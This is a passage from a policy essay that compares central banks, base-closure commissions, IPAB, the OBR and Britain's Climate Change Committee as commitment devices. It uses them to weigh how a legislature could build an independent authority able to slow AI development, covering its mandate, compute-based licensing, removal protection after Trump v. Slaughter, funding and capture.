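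By the standard in the first section, the Fed did not bind Nixon. He did not need to dismiss anyone or change the law, so he lost almost nothing by overriding it. Burns remained chair until 1978, so a measure based on turnover would not have detected Nixon's pressure on him. Much the same statute also allowed Paul Volcker, within ten years of Nixon's campaign against Burns, to raise interest rates to nearly 20% and keep policy tight through a deep recession.

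### Turkey

A 2001 law gave Turkey's central bank control of interest rates and its governor a five-year term. In July 2018, as the country moved to a presidential system, decrees gave President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan the power to appoint the governor. He dismissed three governors in the next three years.

| Governor | In office | Main interest rate, start to end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Murat Çetinkaya | April 2016 to July 2019 | 7.5% to 24% |
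| Murat Uysal | July 2019 to November 2020 | 24% to 10.25% |
| Naci Ağbal | November 2020 to March 2021 | 10.25% to 19% |
| Şahap Kavcıoğlu | March 2021 to June 2023 | 19% to 8.5% |

President Erdoğan dismissed Çetinkaya, the governor of Turkey's central bank, in 2019 and complained that he had refused to cut interest rates. Çetinkaya's successor, Uysal, cut rates but lost the job when the lira reached a record low. The next governor, Ağbal, raised rates, and Erdoğan dismissed him in March 2021, two days after the last increase. The lira fell by as much as 15% when trading resumed. Ağbal's replacement, Kavcıoğlu, began cutting rates that September, even though inflation was close to 20%.

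Annual inflation in Turkey rose from about 16% in March 2021 to more than 85% in October 2022. Energy prices were rising everywhere after Russia invaded Ukraine, but inflation in the euro area peaked at 10.6% that October, so most of the difference must have come from Turkey's own policies. After winning re-election in 2023, Erdoğan appointed new officials, who raised the main interest rate to 50% by March 2024.

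Turkey's central bank resisted for a few months at a time, but each dismissal weakened the next governor's position. Investors punished the interference, and the lira lost about 44% of its value against the dollar in 2021. The government carried on for another year and a half, although a penalty on that scale might have been expected to deter an impatient government.

*Exchange Rate and Inflation Under Weak Monetary Policy* (Gürkaynak, Kısacıkoğlu and Lee, 2023) traces the policy to the government's belief that high interest rates cause inflation, so impatience may not have been the main problem. Someone who believes this will see rising prices as a reason to cut rates further. Similarly, a president who believed that faster AI development made the world safer would treat a warning from an AI authority as a reason to speed up, and a penalty designed to offset impatience would then be too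 small.

### The Federal Reserve in 2025 and 2026

So far, the Fed has resisted President Donald Trump's demands better than it resisted Nixon's. Since August 2025, Trump has tried to dismiss Lisa Cook, one of the Fed's governors, over an allegation, which she denies, that she committed mortgage fraud before joining the Fed. In June 2026 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Cook*, blocked the dismissal while the litigation continues.

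Trump then tried a different approach, setting up a committee in October to investigate Cook (PBS News, *Trump establishes committee to investigate Federal Reserve's Lisa Cook*, 2026). It consists of Trump's top economic adviser and two other officials he chose. Cook has refused to attend its hearing, and her lawyer called the panel a façade for a decision already made (ABC News, *Federal Reserve's Cook refuses to participate in White House hearing*, 2026). The hearing is now due on 14 December (Talking Points Memo, *Fed Governor Lisa Cook Won't Attend 'Unfair Hearing' in Surreal, SCOTUS-Caused Performance*, 2026).

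Trump also chose a new chair. When Kevin Warsh replaced Jerome Powell in late May, Trump said he was confident Warsh would lower rates and would not have picked him otherwise. In June, the committee voted 12–0 against the cut Trump wanted (Kuttner 2026, *Kevin Warsh Decides Not to Be Trump’s Toady*).

On 16 September the Fed went further and raised its rate by a quarter of a point, to a range of 3.75% to 4%, its first increase in three years. The vote was unanimous, according to *TIME Reports Federal Reserve Raises Rates Under New Chair Kevin Warsh* (2026). Trump demanded lower rates "AND FAST" and called the board "very hostile". Ruberry (2026) reported the next day, in *Trump backs Fed’s Warsh following rate hike*, that Trump spared Warsh himself.

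This meets the standard for binding a government, because the Fed raised rates even though the president had called for lower ones, tried to remove a governor and appointed the chair. One reason may be that the appointment backfired. Reuters' *Warsh says politics played no role in Fed's rate decision* (2026) attributes Warsh's hard line to persistent inflation and to investors' doubts about his independence. A chair whom investors suspect of taking orders has more need to prove his independence, and raising rates is the obvious way to do it.

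Events since September are harder to read. On 28 October, six days before the midterm elections, the Fed left rates unchanged. Cook and Beth Hammack, the head of the Cleveland Fed, voted for another increase (Gioino, *For the first time since 1992, a Fed governor and president dissented*, 2026). Warsh said he had heard no mention of politics or elections at the meeting. He also acknowledged that inflation had been above the 2% goal for close to six years (Federal Reserve, *Transcript of Chairman Warsh’s Press Conference Opening Statement*, 2026). The committee may have had good reasons to wait for more data. Two dissents in favour of tighter policy are too few to suggest a repeat of 1972, but a longer run of them would be worth watching.

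The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's direct calls with Fed Chair Warsh revive independence concerns* reports that Trump has also repeatedly called Warsh directly to ask for advice on Iran, AI and the economy. Drechsel found only nine contacts between Trump and the Fed chair in Trump's whole first term, though he used records less detailed than the presidential diaries. The calls have not produced a rate cut. But if Cook loses her seat, Trump will be able to fill it, and the other governors will know that a president can remove them too.

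Legal protection has helped the Fed, but it probably would not have been enough on its own. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter*, by the political scientist Sarah Binder and the investment manager Mark Spindel, argues that the Fed's autonomy depends on support from members of Congress, investors and judges.

### Which of these advantages an AI authority would have

Central banks work towards a target that outsiders can check, because a separate agency publishes the inflation rate every month. An AI authority could measure the pace of development, perhaps through the computing power that companies use for training, but its purpose is to avoid harm, and nobody can measure the harm it has avoided. A legislature could set a numerical limit on that pace and judge the authority by it. But the measure would have to be revised as the technology changed, and every revision would give an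 impatient government an opportunity to loosen the limit.

Investors would be less likely to side with an AI authority than with a central bank. Lenders and holders of a currency lose when a government forces its central bank to tolerate inflation, so they sell, and the government notices. Investors' support for central banks also has limits. The Dow Jones share index fell 1.2% on the day of the Federal Reserve's September rate increase, although stocks rallied the next day, according to CBS News' *What the Fed's interest rate hike reveals about Warsh, Trump and inflation* (2026). If a president dismissed the head of the AI authority, the shares of developers and chip makers would probably rise, giving the government an immediate reward, whereas Turkey's government saw its currency fall.

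An AI authority would also need an organised group with a reason to defend it. If Posen is right, the financial sector has defended central banks in this way. The people who would benefit from avoiding an AI catastrophe far outnumber lenders, but they are not organised, and most of the benefit lies in the future. The AI employees who asked for a way to pace development could form a core of support. A company obeying a speed limit also has an interest in its competitors obeying it. It is much less clear that companies would defend the authority against a government offering to lift the limit for all of them at once.

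A government would also gain more from overruling an AI authority than from overruling a central bank. Nixon's pressure produced no lasting gain in output, and economists could eventually tell his successors so. A government that lifted a limit on AI development would get faster AI, with the revenue and growth that come with it, so it would not learn to leave the authority alone next time.

The most serious difference is that voters feel the effects of bad monetary policy while it can still be corrected. Inflation takes a year or two to respond to interest rates, which is long enough for a president to win an election first. But Turkey reversed course less than two years after it began cutting rates in 2021, and many countries strengthened their central banks after living through high inflation. A catastrophe from AI might give no such warning and leave no chance to correct the mistake. Until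 then, a slowdown that is preventing a disaster looks the same as one that was never needed, so each quiet year makes the authority's critics more persuasive. Dangerous behaviour in tests and accidents short of a catastrophe could provide some evidence, but the authority would need the power to collect and publish it without the government's permission.

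## Delegation in climate, budget, health and defence policy

Few bodies that governments set up to keep themselves to a plan have as much support as a central bank, and those with more power did not always do better. In the United States, the commissions that closed military bases and a board meant to hold down the cost of Medicare, the public health insurance programme for older people, could act unless Congress stopped them. In Britain, the Office for Budget Responsibility and the Climate Change Committee can only advise and report.

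### Closing military bases

When a military base closes, the district loses jobs and its member of Congress probably loses votes, while the savings are spread across the country. In 1977 Congress passed a law requiring long assessments before any large closure, and people could challenge these assessments in court. The law effectively stopped the Department of Defense from closing major bases, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Excess Military Infrastructure and the Base Realignment and Closure (BRAC) Process* (2025).

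In 1988 Congress created a process to overcome its own reluctance to close military bases. The defence secretary proposed a list of bases to close or reorganise, and an independent commission could add or remove bases. In the later version of the process, the president had to accept the commission's whole list or send it back. If he accepted it, Congress had 45 days to reject the whole list by joint resolution. Otherwise, the defence department had to start work within two years and finish within six.

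Members of Congress could save their own base only by rejecting the entire closure list. The president could veto a resolution rejecting a list he had just approved, so in practice opponents needed two-thirds of both chambers. Their best result was a 2005 House vote, which they lost by 324 to 85.

Base closures took place in five rounds, in 1988, 1991, 1993, 1995 and 2005. *Military Base Closures* (Lockwood 2002) reports that the first four covered 97 major bases and that the Defense Department finished the work on schedule in 2001. It cites an official estimate of about $15.5 billion in net savings. The 2005 round is harder to defend on cost. The commission called the department's forecast of $49 billion in savings over 20 years "vastly overestimated", and *Military Bases* (2018), by GAO, Congress's auditor, found that the department had generally not measured whether the round met its goals.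 But the closures went ahead, which is what matters for judging the commitment device.

The base-closure commissions clearly bound the members whose districts were on the list, but it is less clear that they bound Congress as a whole. About four-fifths of the House voted to let the 2005 list stand, so most members either wanted the closures or didn't mind them. The commissions solved a coordination problem, in which nearly everyone wants some bases closed but nobody volunteers their own. That is easier than holding a government to a plan that most of its members now want to drop.

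Presidents could also be tempted to get around the closure list. Bill Clinton accepted the 1995 list but proposed that private contractors keep the work and many of the jobs at two large air force depots in California and Texas. Republicans in Congress saw this as a way of evading the list before the 1996 election, and it made them less willing to support further rounds. Congress rejected a request for two more rounds in 1998 and ignored another request in 1999, according to Pentz (2018), in *BRAC overview*.

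Congress authorised the 2005 round of base closures in December 2001, and that authority expired in 2006. During a round, bases closed unless Congress acted to stop it, but once the authority expired, any further closures required Congress to act. The Department of Defense asked for another round in every budget from fiscal year 2013 to 2018. Congress refused each time, and the department has not asked since. In 2017 the department estimated that 22% of its infrastructure was surplus, though GAO found the method unreliable.

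### The Medicare board that never met

The Affordable Care Act, President Obama's 2010 health reform, used a similar default for a permanent body, the Independent Payment Advisory Board (IPAB). The president would nominate its 15 members and the Senate would confirm them. If Medicare spending per person was projected to grow faster than a set target, the board would propose savings. The health secretary would then have to carry them out unless Congress passed a different plan that saved as much.

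The board's power was narrow. As Reeves notes, the law barred it from rationing care, raising taxes, increasing premiums or restricting benefits, which left it little to cut except payments to doctors, hospitals and other providers. Opponents called it a "death panel" anyway. Spending then grew slowly and never breached the target, and Obama never nominated any members. The mechanism could still operate without them, because the law required the health secretary to write the proposals if the board failed to, but the board had nobody to speak for it. Reeves argued in 2015 that IPAB should at least have members in case spending jumped.

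The drafters had also tried to make IPAB hard to abolish. The Act set out a special resolution for ending it, which members of Congress had to introduce by 1 February 2017 and pass by 15 August with three-fifths of both chambers. Congress missed that window, but the special procedure did not stop it from repealing the board six months later in an ordinary budget law, which President Trump signed on 9 February 2018.

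AJMC's *Goodbye, IPAB* (2018) reports that almost the whole medical profession wanted the board abolished. ASA (2018), the American anaesthetists' society, objected to "non-elected and unaccountable appointees" and complained that the cuts would fall mainly on physicians, since hospitals were exempt until 2020. In July 2017 a coalition of health companies argued to Congress for repeal, but acknowledged that the latest official projections had not triggered action by the board (Grealy, *Examining Bipartisan Legislation to Improve the Medicare Program*, 2017). That November the House voted for repeal by 307 to 111, although the Congressional Budget Office expected repeal to cost $17.5 billion over ten years.

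Congress repealed IPAB years before the first cut was likely, whereas in the simple model of present bias a government abandons its plan only when the sacrifice is due. A change in party control explains part of this. Democrats had created the board, and Republicans controlled both chambers by 2017, but many Democrats also voted for repeal. Providers had been lobbying since 2010, and legislators could please them immediately by giving up savings that nobody would miss for years.

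Delaying the date when repeal took effect would not have helped much, because the lobbyists would have been grateful as soon as the vote passed. An authority created to slow AI if it becomes dangerous would be vulnerable to repeal in the same way. It might have nothing to do for years, while the companies it could one day restrict would have strong reasons to get rid of it.

### The Office for Budget Responsibility and the mini-budget

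The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), set up in 2010, produces the British government's official economic forecasts and judges whether the government is likely to meet its own budget rules. It cannot block a budget. Reeves classes it as advice, the weakest of three kinds of commitment device, below public goals and institutions with decision-making power.

On 23 September 2022 Kwasi Kwarteng, the chancellor in Liz Truss's new government, announced tax cuts worth about £45 billion a year. The Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR) had offered to prepare a forecast, but Kwarteng went ahead without one.

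The pound fell to about $1.03 the following Monday, its lowest ever. The interest rate on 30-year government bonds rose from below 4% to about 5% within days. Pension funds that had invested with borrowed money then had to sell bonds to raise cash, which pushed prices down further. On 28 September, the Bank of England offered to buy up to £65 billion of government bonds. Truss dismissed Kwarteng on 14 October. His successor, Jeremy Hunt, cancelled most of the tax cuts three days later, and Truss announced her resignation on 20 October.

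The OBR did not bind the government in September, but bond investors forced the government to return to it within a month. Refusing a free forecast invites suspicion that the government knows what it would show, but we don't know how much the missing forecast contributed to the fall in bond prices. Investors also disliked the borrowing itself, interest rates were rising around the world, and Bank of England researchers later attributed at least half of the fall to the pension funds' forced sales.

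The penalty was large, and it came fast enough that even a very impatient government would have given it full weight. It did not deter Truss and Kwarteng because they did not expect it. Later chancellors expect such a penalty, so the OBR is probably stronger now than it was before Truss and Kwarteng ignored it.

The Labour government elected in 2024 also passed the Budget Responsibility Act 2024, which requires a government planning tax or spending measures that cost at least 1% of GDP in any year to ask the OBR for an assessment first. If it doesn't, the OBR must tell the House of Commons Treasury Committee and produce its own assessment as soon as it can. A chancellor can therefore still announce measures without an assessment, but can no longer prevent the OBR from publishing one. Temporary measures in an emergency are exempt. This is sensible, since a government may need to spend heavily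 in a pandemic before anyone can produce a forecast, but a chancellor who wants to act quickly will be tempted to claim an emergency when there isn't one.

### The Climate Change Committee

The Climate Change Act 2008 committed Britain to a long-term cut in greenhouse gas emissions. In 2019 Parliament raised the target to net zero by 2050. The Act also requires the government to set five-year legal limits on emissions, called "carbon budgets", about twelve years before each period begins. The Climate Change Committee recommends the level of each budget and reports to Parliament every year on progress. Ministers may reject its advice, but must publish their reasons.

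Every government so far has set the carbon budgets at the level the committee recommended, and Britain met the first three, which ran from 2008 to 2022. Meeting them is limited evidence that the budgets constrained governments, because emissions were about 15% below the third budget, helped by the decline of coal and the pandemic.

The fourth budget, for 2023 to 2027, was a better test, and here the Act did bind an influential part of the government. George Osborne, the chancellor, thought the budget too strict when the government adopted it in 2011, and the cabinet agreed to it only with a review in 2014. The Act lets ministers change a budget only if circumstances have changed significantly, and they must ask the committee first. The committee advised that nothing had changed enough to justify a looser limit, and in July 2014 the government left the budget unchanged.

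But the costs were nine years away, and governments found it harder to keep to the policies needed to meet the budgets. In September 2023 Rishi Sunak delayed the ban on new petrol and diesel cars from 2030 to 2035 and weakened the plan to phase out gas boilers, while saying that he still supported net zero. The committee could only point out that this made the targets harder to reach. Campaigners twice persuaded the High Court, in 2022 and 2024, that the government's plans for meeting its budgets did not satisfy the Act. Each time ministers had to write a new plan, though it is harder for a court to make a government carry out a credible plan than to make it produce one.

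Researchers have mostly studied the committee's influence on debate. *The influence of climate change advisory bodies on political debates* (Averchenkova, Fankhauser and Finnegan, 2021) covers every mention of the committee in Parliament from 2008 to 2018. All the main parties used the committee's analysis, increasingly over time, to hold ministers to account and to argue for more ambitious policy. The study found little sign that politicians distorted the committee's work or used it just to justify decisions they had already made. Averchenkova and colleagues describe the committee chiefly as a "knowledge broker", a source of information that politicians on different sides trust.

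However, citations in debate do not show that policy changed. The main parties also agreed about the Act in those years, after it passed its final Commons vote by 463 to 3, and trusted advice is easier to give when nobody powerful objects to the goal. The Tyndall Centre's *How to boost the policy impact of climate advisory bodies* reports that more than 40 countries now have such bodies, but their influence varies. ScienceBrief's *Independent expert advisory bodies facilitate ambitious climate policy responses* reports that researchers thought the advisory council had made little difference in Denmark, where the parties commit themselves through agreements with one another.

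A government can also weaken an advisory body without changing the law. Research Professional News' *Climate change advice under threat, report finds* (2018) reported the same researchers' warning that lost funding and slow recruitment could undermine the committee. After its chair, Lord Deben, left in 2023, the committee had no permanent chair for about two years.

The agreement between the parties ended in October 2025, when the Conservative leader, Kemi Badenoch, promised to repeal the Act if her party won a majority at the next election. Ward (2025) disputed her case in *Badenoch makes false claims in attack on Climate Change Act*. Theresa May, the Conservative prime minister who had introduced the net-zero target, called the plan a catastrophic mistake. The Conservatives' rival Reform UK, which Carbon Brief's *Factcheck* (2026) describes as a major force in British politics, opposes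 net zero.

The committee has carried on as before. In February 2025 it had recommended cutting emissions to 87% below their 1990 level by 2040, and Carbon Brief's *Reducing emissions 87% by 2040 would help ‘cut household costs by £1,400’* (2025) put the benefit to households in its headline. In June 2026 the committee argued that faster electrification was the best way to lower energy bills, as Carbon Brief's *CCC* (2026) reported. A body that can only persuade has good reason to talk about bills, because voters and ministers care about them now. It would be harder to find a similar argument for an AI slowdown.

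Ed Miliband, the energy secretary, accepted the advice and set the seventh budget at 535 million tonnes for 2038 to 2042 (Miliband, 2026). The House of Lords voted 61 to 60 for a motion regretting the decision (UK Parliament, *Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026), but such motions have no legal effect. The Commons approved the budget on 24 June by 329 votes to 93 (TheyWorkForYou, *Draft Carbon Budget Order 2026*, 2026), and all 85 Conservatives who voted opposed it.

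In that debate the minister, Katie White, warned against the temptation "to postpone difficult decisions for another Parliament, another Government or another generation", according to Westminster Brief's *Climate Change* (2026). But the vote was an easy decision, because later governments will have to do nearly all the work needed to meet a budget for 2038.

By early September, a private member's bill to repeal the Act was before the Commons (UK Parliament, *Climate Change Act 2008 (Repeal) Bill*, 2026). Such bills rarely pass without the government's support, so the greater threat is that a party that opposes the Act wins an election. It could then abolish both the budgets and the committee with an ordinary majority. This danger has little to do with present bias, because Badenoch rejects the plan itself rather than supporting it and balking at the cost. Commitment devices of this kind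 are designed to hold a government to its own intentions, so there is much less justification for using them to bind a successor who never shared those intentions.

### What separates the four

| Body | Power | If politicians do nothing | Lifetime | Who appoints members | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base closure commissions | Draw up a list that Congress can only reject whole | Bases close, once the president has approved the list | One or a few rounds at a time | President, after consulting congressional leaders, with Senate consent | All five lists took effect; no new round since 2005 |
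| IPAB | Impose Medicare savings unless Congress finds others | Savings take effect | Permanent | President, with Senate consent | Repealed before it had members |
| OBR | Forecast and assess | An assessment appears, but the policy stands | Permanent | Chancellor, with the consent of a Commons committee | Bypassed in 2022, stronger since |
| Climate Change Committee | Advise and report | Existing carbon budgets stay in force, but no new policies follow | Permanent | UK and devolved governments | Budgets set as advised; policies slipped; repeal threatened |

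The two American bodies had much the same default, but it worked only for the base closures. The most likely reason is that each closure list was settled within months of being published. Towns that feared closure had little time to organise, and towns left off the list no longer had a reason to fight it. IPAB threatened every Medicare provider for eight years without ever naming the losers, so all of them had reason to keep fighting it.

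An AI slowdown might have to last for years, longer than a short-lived power would. This was not a problem for the base commissions because a closed base is hard to reopen, but a developer that has paused can start training again the day the limit ends. A legislature could still use the short, all-or-nothing procedure to start a slowdown, but it would need something else to keep the slowdown going.

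If the president failed to send the commission's list to Congress in time, the round ended, as the Congressional Research Service's *Base Closure and Realignment (BRAC)* explains. Inaction therefore favoured closure only once the list had reached Congress. A slowdown law with the same design would let a reluctant president stop the process without having to defend a veto.

Appointment rules seem to have made less difference than one might expect. The base commissions and IPAB had nearly identical rules but opposite results. The rules matter more for bodies that last, since a government has years to leave seats empty or fill them with allies. The OBR has the best protection of the four here, because the chancellor needs the Treasury Committee's consent to appoint or dismiss its leading members.

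### Independence in law and in practice

Four cases are too few to show how often legally independent agencies stay independent of politicians in practice, but political scientists have compared larger numbers of regulators, mostly in western Europe. In *The Formal Independence of Regulators* (2005), Fabrizio Gilardi scored the formal independence of agencies in 17 countries and seven sectors from 0 to 1, much as Cukierman and colleagues had done for central banks. The score covered the terms of the agency's head and board, its relations with government and parliament, its control of its own money and staff, and its powers.

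Gilardi found that governments gave the most independence to regulators of markets such as telecoms and electricity, where companies would not invest without some assurance that politicians would leave the rules alone. Food safety and environmental agencies got much less. Agencies also tended to have less independence in countries where many parties or institutions must agree to change policy, presumably because policy there is already hard to reverse. An AI authority would resemble the safety agencies more than the market regulators, since the companies it restrained would not ask for it to be independent. If this pattern holds, governments will not give an AI authority much independence unless someone else insists on it.

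Martino Maggetti's *De Facto Independence After Delegation* (2007) compared how free 16 European agencies were in practice from both politicians and the industries they regulated. It found that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for independence in practice. Older agencies were freer, as were those that belonged to strong European networks of regulators or worked in countries where many actors could block a change of policy. The sample was small, and the measure relied partly on what agency staff said about themselves. By contrast, *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), by Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop, found that formal independence does make agencies more independent in practice.

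The two findings are compatible if the law helps on average but other things can outweigh it. A new AI authority would have little besides the law to rely on, because it would be young and at first have few counterparts abroad. Maggetti's results are another reason to create it well before a slowdown is due, since it would need time to build a reputation and links with similar bodies elsewhere. IPAB had eight years and gained neither, because it had no staff and nothing to do. Creating the authority early is useful only if it has routine work from the start, such as testing models and publishing the results.

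## Setting up an authority with the power to slow AI

A law that creates an AI authority must specify the authority's purpose and powers, who can dismiss its members, who funds it, how the government can overrule it and who it answers to. In the United States, dismissal is now the hardest to settle, because the Supreme Court ruled in June 2026 that the president can fire the heads of most federal agencies at will.

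### Mandate

A legislature could tell the authority to keep the risk from AI acceptably low and leave the rest to its judgement. That mandate would never go out of date, but unelected officials would decide how much risk the country should accept, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether the officials were doing their job.

A limit on the computing power that companies may use to train a model is much easier to check, but it goes out of date quickly. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) cites estimates that better methods cut the computing power needed for a given level of ability by a factor of between 3 and 60 every year. To continue to cover equally capable models, a limit would have to fall by a factor of 27 in three years at the lowest estimate, or in about ten months at the highest. The best compromise is probably for the legislature to define the abilities that worry it, and for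 the authority to turn them into a computing limit by a published method.

The authority should also have only one job. The US Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated its safety until Congress split it up in 1974. An AI authority with a duty to promote growth would face the same temptation as the government that created it. Over-caution makes an authority more likely to be overruled, but legislators who fear it can set a looser limit themselves.

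### Powers to build before anyone needs them

An authority that could only block the release of dangerous models would leave those models running inside the companies that made them. Barnett argues that governments need to control training instead. A leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips to train, but it can run on a few. The largest open models take up only about a terabyte, and nobody has found a way to prove to a rival state that every copy of a model has been deleted.

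The law must also settle what happens if the authority does nothing. If companies may train whatever they like until the authority orders them to stop, a government can end a slowdown by preventing the authority from acting. The limit stays in place without any action by the authority if companies need a licence for every training run above it. Military base closures had a similar default, since they went ahead unless Congress objected.

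An authority can license only the training runs it can detect. Barnett lists what governments would have to put in place first: a record of where AI chips are, chips that report their own location, monitoring that can tell training from ordinary use, compulsory reports on what new models can do, and perhaps permanent inspectors at the companies. Barnett considers some setbacks reversible, such as the companies' growing political influence. But finding chips that have already spread around the world would be difficult, and undoing advances in training methods or the release of a dangerous model would be almost impossible.

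Governments may not see the point of no return coming, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many, or can tell before a model is trained what it will be able to do. Barnett works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours an international halt, and these classifications are judgements rather than measurements. But a chip register costs little compared with a slowdown, so even an impatient government might pay for one. The register would make a slowdown quicker to start and remove the excuse that one is impossible, though it would not bind the government to slow down.

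### Appointment and removal

Legislatures usually protect an authority in three ways. They give its members long, overlapping terms, so that no government can quickly replace a majority. They take part in choosing the members. They also give members removal protection, which means the government can dismiss them only for stated causes such as neglect of duty. Federal Reserve governors, for example, have 14-year terms and need the Senate's approval, and the president can dismiss them only "for cause".

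Members of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, had similar protection until 2026. In March 2025 President Trump fired its two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them would be inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. The Supreme Court had upheld the FTC's removal protection in 1935, reasoning that the commission exercised no executive power. It overturned that precedent by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter* on 29 June 2026.

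Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president alone, and that officials who use it act on the president's behalf, so the president must be free to dismiss them. He relied on debates in the first Congress, in 1789, and on a 1926 decision about a postmaster. The FTC exercises executive power because it issues binding rules, decides cases against companies itself and sues them in federal court. An authority that limited training, granted licences and punished violations would have similar powers. National Law Review's *Supreme Court Rules That Independent Agency Commissioners Can Be Terminated* (2026) interprets the decision as covering the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which would otherwise be a natural model for an AI regulator.

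Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented, joined by Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson. They objected that no provision of the Constitution specifically addresses removal and that Congress had been creating independent agencies since 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026).

### The exception for the Federal Reserve

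On the same day, the Supreme Court voted five to four in *Trump v. Cook* (2026) to keep Lisa Cook on the Federal Reserve's board. The immediate ground was the narrow one that the president must tell a governor the charges against her and let her answer them before dismissing her. But the majority also held that her protection from removal is constitutional.

Roberts, who wrote this opinion too, based the exception on history. During the Revolutionary War, Congress printed so much money that the currency became almost worthless, and Congress realised it would have to "tie its own hands". In 1791 it chartered a national bank run by directors who answered only to private shareholders. Alexander Hamilton wanted them to resist "the temptations of momentary exigencies", which resembles the modern argument for commitment devices against present bias. The majority placed the Federal Reserve in this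 tradition.

Hamilton's argument could also be made for an AI authority, but an AI authority has no such history. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court may judge other agencies by whether the founding generation had something comparable, and AI regulation has no obvious 18th-century counterpart. Congress could try giving the job to the Federal Reserve, but the Court declined, in a footnote to its *Cook* opinion, to endorse new regulatory powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

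The votes are also discouraging. Roberts and Brett Kavanaugh were the only justices in both majorities. The three dissenters in *Slaughter* would presumably uphold removal protection for an AI authority, but its supporters would probably also need both Roberts and Kavanaugh, who have treated the Federal Reserve as a special case.

The Court did not define the outer limits of executive power or rule on specialised tribunals such as the Tax Court, and it suggested that bodies that only investigate and inform may fall outside the rule. Justice Clarence Thomas joined all of the *Slaughter* opinion except that part. The ruling also leaves unclear what protection civil servants still have. Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia, told the ABA Journal that it could give Trump direct control over virtually all federal employees. An AI authority would depend on its technical staff for evidence,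 so a president who controlled those staff might be able to silence it without dismissing its leaders.

Some commentators doubt that the loss of removal protection matters much. MacCarthy (2026), in *The Supreme Court’s Decision in Trump v. Slaughter is Misguided*, expects a fairly minor increase in the president's power. Transformer's *SCOTUS killed the independent agency. AI governance doesn’t need one* argues that agencies' independence was always partly an illusion, because members had reasons to please the president anyway. Nixon's success with Arthur Burns supports this view. But Trump tried to fire both Slaughter and Cook, and so far only Slaughter has lost her seat. The Federal Reserve's allies may explain part of the difference, but the law probably explains much of it.

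### What American legislators can still build

The Congressional Research Service points out that Congress can still require a quorum or a supermajority for an agency to act. These rules risk paralysing most agencies, but paralysis in an authority that licenses AI training would keep the limit in place, because the authority could not issue new licences. A president who fired every member could not get a licence for a favoured company until the Senate had approved enough replacements, but could still tell officials not to pursue companies that train AI without a licence.

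To guard against that, Congress could let states and rival companies sue. American courts generally hear only plaintiffs who have suffered a concrete injury, which would probably exclude a citizen who fears a catastrophe but not a company that lost business to a competitor that broke the limit. Federal judges serve for life, so they have better protection from removal than any agency head. But they are poorly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous, so lawsuits are better suited to enforcing simple duties, such as a ban on unlicensed training above a fixed limit.

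The president has no authority over state officials, so states can create independent agencies. Illinois now requires annual independent audits of leading AI developers, and Connecticut is trying out state-approved verifiers (Wilf-Townsend, 2026, *How Trump v. Slaughter Strengthens the Case for Third-Party AI Regulation*). But federal law can override state law. Days after the *Slaughter* ruling, the FTC asserted that its statute could displace certain state AI laws (Branch, 2026, *The Federal Trade Commission After Trump v. Slaughter*). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* also finds that the strictest state bills have failed, while modest ones that match what companies already do have become law. A state authority might therefore be independent but have little power.

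Congress could also create a body that tests models and publishes the results. A possible model is its own auditor, GAO, whose head serves for 15 years and cannot be dismissed by the president. In 1986 the Supreme Court held that an official whom Congress can remove may not carry out the laws, so a body modelled on GAO could issue warnings but could not stop anyone. Wilf-Townsend favours private auditors under long government licences, whose leaders the president could not fire, but accepts that a federal agency would still oversee them, because the Court may also limit how much power Congress can give to private bodies.

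| Form | Who can remove its leaders | What it can do | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Federal agency | President, at will | Issue licences, make rules, punish violations | The president can replace its leaders |
| State agency | Depends on state law | Regulate companies within the state's reach | Congress can override it |
| Duties enforced in federal court | Congress, by impeaching judges | Stop clear violations | Someone with a right to sue must do so |
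| Auditor under Congress | Congress | Test, investigate and publish | It cannot stop a company |
| Private certifiers | Their owners, within the terms of the licence | Test and certify | They may go easy on the companies that pay them |

### Europe and Britain

European law poses fewer obstacles. The European Union's AI Act lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. The Commission's AI Office does this work. No national government can dismiss the commissioners, which gives the office some independence, but the Commission also has a duty to promote European industry. EU courts have long limited the discretion of separate agencies, although in 2014 they let the EU's securities regulator ban short selling under closely defined conditions. A separate AI agency with a similarly precise power might survive a legal challenge.

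EU law can also protect national regulators. In 2014 the Court of Justice found that Hungary had broken EU law by ending its data protection supervisor's term early. The ruling came more than two years after he left office, which would be a long time in an AI slowdown.

Whatever protection Britain's Parliament gives an AI authority, a later Parliament can remove it with an ordinary majority. Ministers can also influence a regulator without changing the law. In January 2025 they pushed out the chair of the competition regulator because they wanted it to do more for growth, and his interim replacement was a former head of Amazon's British business. Britain's AI Security Institute tests advanced models, but it is part of a government department and has no power to stop them.

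### Money, staff and capture

If an authority depends on an annual budget, politicians can quietly weaken it each year by cutting its funding. The Federal Reserve avoids this by funding its own operations. But independent funding does not protect an agency from its own leaders or from Congress. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau draws its money from the Federal Reserve, and in 2025 its acting director, a Trump appointee, told the Fed that the bureau needed no more money for the time being. Congress later cut the maximum the bureau could draw by almost half.

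A levy on AI companies would fund the authority outside the annual budget. The levy should not be a fee for each licence, because the authority would then lose money whenever it refused one. A charge based on how many chips a company owns, set several years ahead, would avoid this.

The authority would also need people who understand the most advanced models. Wilf-Townsend notes that government agencies struggle to pay for scarce technical talent. A legislature can exempt the authority from civil service pay scales, but most qualified candidates will come from a few companies and may hope to return. Hiring them risks capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates. A ban on joining an AI company for a year or two after leaving would reduce that risk, but it would also deter some recruits.

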